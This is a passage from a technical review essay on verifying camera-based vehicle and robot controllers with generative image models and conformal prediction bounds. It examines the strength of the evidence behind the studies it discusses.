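Ma and Wu also train the controller so that more starts pass. They begin with a controller that already performs well, then minimise a weighted sum of a performance loss and a safety loss. If $\ell_K$ and $u_K$ are the verifier's lower and upper bounds on a safety score, such as the distance from the middle of the lane, the safety loss for one start is

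$$L_{\text{safety}} = \frac{|\ell_K| + |u_K|}{K - 1}.$$

For example, if the bounds after 11 steps are −0.3 m and 0.5 m, the loss is 0.08. α,β-CROWN computes the bounds and can also compute how they change with the controller's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can tighten them. The loss falls if the vehicle stays closer to the centre or if the bounds become less loose.

The training program also keeps a store of starts with high losses and draws part of each batch from it, favouring the worst. It begins with a short horizon and lengthens it gradually, because bounds over many steps are too loose at first to guide the training.

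The team tested the method on taxiing in X-Plane, lane following in CARLA, a drone in a third simulator and a 1:10 scale car in a miniature city. The driving and taxiing images are 8×16 pixels and the drone's are 64×64, all greyscale. The method produced higher guaranteed percentages than three earlier ways of training safe controllers. One of those failed completely on the drone because it has to verify the controller on every possible image.

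These percentages depend on the assumption about $\epsilon$, and the evidence for it is thin. For each test image, the team searched for the latent values that gave the closest generated image, then averaged the squared pixel errors. The average fell quickly as they increased the number of latent variables from 2 to 64. But the assumption limits the largest error, which can be high for a few images even when the average is low. The paper reports no value of $\epsilon$ for the experiments, so it is unclear whether the computed sets include the extra margin that the theorem requires. For the same mean squared error, that margin would also grow with the number of pixels. An error of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of 0.36 for 128 pixels but 2.0 for the drone's 4,096.

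Some of the safety limits lie beyond the training data. The CARLA generator was trained on images from positions up to 0.8 m from the lane's centre, but the car counts as safe up to 1 m. For the aircraft, the training data stop at 10 m and the safety limit is 12.5 m. A run that goes beyond the training range relies on generated images of positions for which the generator had no examples. The properties listed for the drone limit its altitude and tilt, but don't require it to avoid the obstacle, as it was trained to do.

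Training and verifying with the same generator is also risky. Gradient descent may find weights that work well on that generator's images because of some quirk the camera doesn't share. The guaranteed percentage would then rise without the vehicle becoming safer. The trained controllers also did well in Ma and Wu's performance tests, which reduces this worry somewhat. Verifying the finished controller with a second, separately trained generator would be a better check.

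The work on the miniature car comes closest to a real camera, because the team adjusted the CARLA generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs from the car's own camera. With so few photographs, the generator can have learned only a small part of what that camera might record.

### Conformal bounds

A different statistical method, conformal prediction, turns past errors into a bound on the next one. An engineer runs the system $n$ times, records the largest error in each run and sorts the results. The largest error in a new run is then at most the

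$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest}$$

recorded value, with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is the 95th smallest. The errors may follow any distribution, but the runs must be exchangeable, which means that the new run could equally well have come at any place among the old ones. Calibration runs on sunny days give no guarantee for a run in fog.

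Geng and colleagues computed 95% statistical bounds for their world models on the gap between a path driven with the simulator's camera and one driven with the image model. Widening the reachable sets by these bounds gives sets that contain the simulator's path from a random start with at least 95% probability. The guarantee then covers the simulator's camera, but it holds for most starts rather than all of them.

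Geng and colleagues had used a similar idea in 2024 to remove the images from verification. They trained several small networks to imitate an image-based controller from the state alone and computed reachable sets for those networks. They then widened the sets by a statistical bound on how much the path or the commands differ from those of the original system. The images affect only the size of this bound, which comes from running the original system.

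Conformal prediction can also supply the error limit in a perception contract, but a limit for single images works poorly for a whole run. If each distance estimate stays within its limit with 95% probability and the errors are independent, the probability that all 238 estimates in a braking run do so is about 5 in a million. To keep the risk for the whole run at 5% by adding up the risks for each image, the engineer would need a limit that fails at most once in 4,760 images, and at least 4,759 calibration images to establish it. It is usually more practical to use the worst error in each run as a single value. This requires only 19 runs for a 95% bound and allows any dependence between successive images.

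### Do failures in a world model recur on real hardware?

If failures found with an image model also happened on real vehicles, that would be good evidence that the model captures what matters. Akinwande and colleagues write that this transfer has been shown, but the robotics paper they cite for it shows something else.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied a two-armed robot that a technician steers remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. They trained a world model to predict the robot's next camera images and joint positions, using only recordings in which nothing went wrong. When the robot does something unfamiliar, the model's predictions become more uncertain. A monitor raises an alarm if this uncertainty passes a threshold set by conformal prediction, with one score per recording.

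The monitor detected 95% of failed runs, mostly dropped cables, and correctly passed 88% of successful ones. These are averages over repeated splits of a very small set, with nine failed runs and 14 successful runs for setting and testing the threshold. Each split used seven runs to set the threshold, too few for any conformal threshold to guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the 95% detection rate is just a test result. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that changing conditions and worn hardware can invalidate even this guarantee.

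The study shows that a world model's uncertainty can flag failures in recordings from a real robot. Finding a failure inside the world model and then reproducing it on the robot would support transfer, but the study did not do this.

For the braking car, the experiment would need to use the few failures that better braking would have prevented, since only those could test whether the image model is realistic. In most of the grey system's falsified cells, the car is too fast and too close for any controller to stop, so a real car with similar brakes would also crash, even if the image model produced random noise.

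### Is the proof still worth having?

A thousand hours of computation proved the grey braking system safe for a set of generated images that may hardly resemble what a camera records. A sceptic can argue that engineers would learn more by driving for the same number of hours and testing the system on real images from the right camera. Cai and colleagues accept the premise, but answer that the method goes beyond simulation and testing because it covers every case in a stated set.

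On the grey braking system, that advantage was small, since the original simulations had apparently classified all but one of the 10,000 cells correctly. But with latent variables confined to ±0.01, a run depends almost entirely on its starting state, and random sampling works very well when so little varies. A proof adds more when the environment varies widely and failures occur only after a particular sequence of conditions. The colour system is closer to this case, but its grid is still unfinished.

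The better argument for these proofs is that they let engineers test single images instead of whole runs. Tests of whole runs may miss a rare sequence of ordinary-looking images that causes a failure. Ma and Wu's theorem shows that no sequence of camera images can cause a failure if every image lies within $\epsilon$ of a generated image for the same state. Engineers can check this condition on stored photographs, one at a time, without waiting for a failure. However, the proof must include the margin $\epsilon$, and the taxiing and braking proofs do not.

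It also requires knowing the vehicle's true state when each photograph was taken. A simulator records this state, and a test vehicle can carry precise positioning equipment to measure it. As with a perception contract, a vehicle in ordinary use can't fully check the condition while driving. If a shadow makes the view from the centreline look like the view from 2 m to the left, the photograph may almost perfectly match an image generated for the wrong position.
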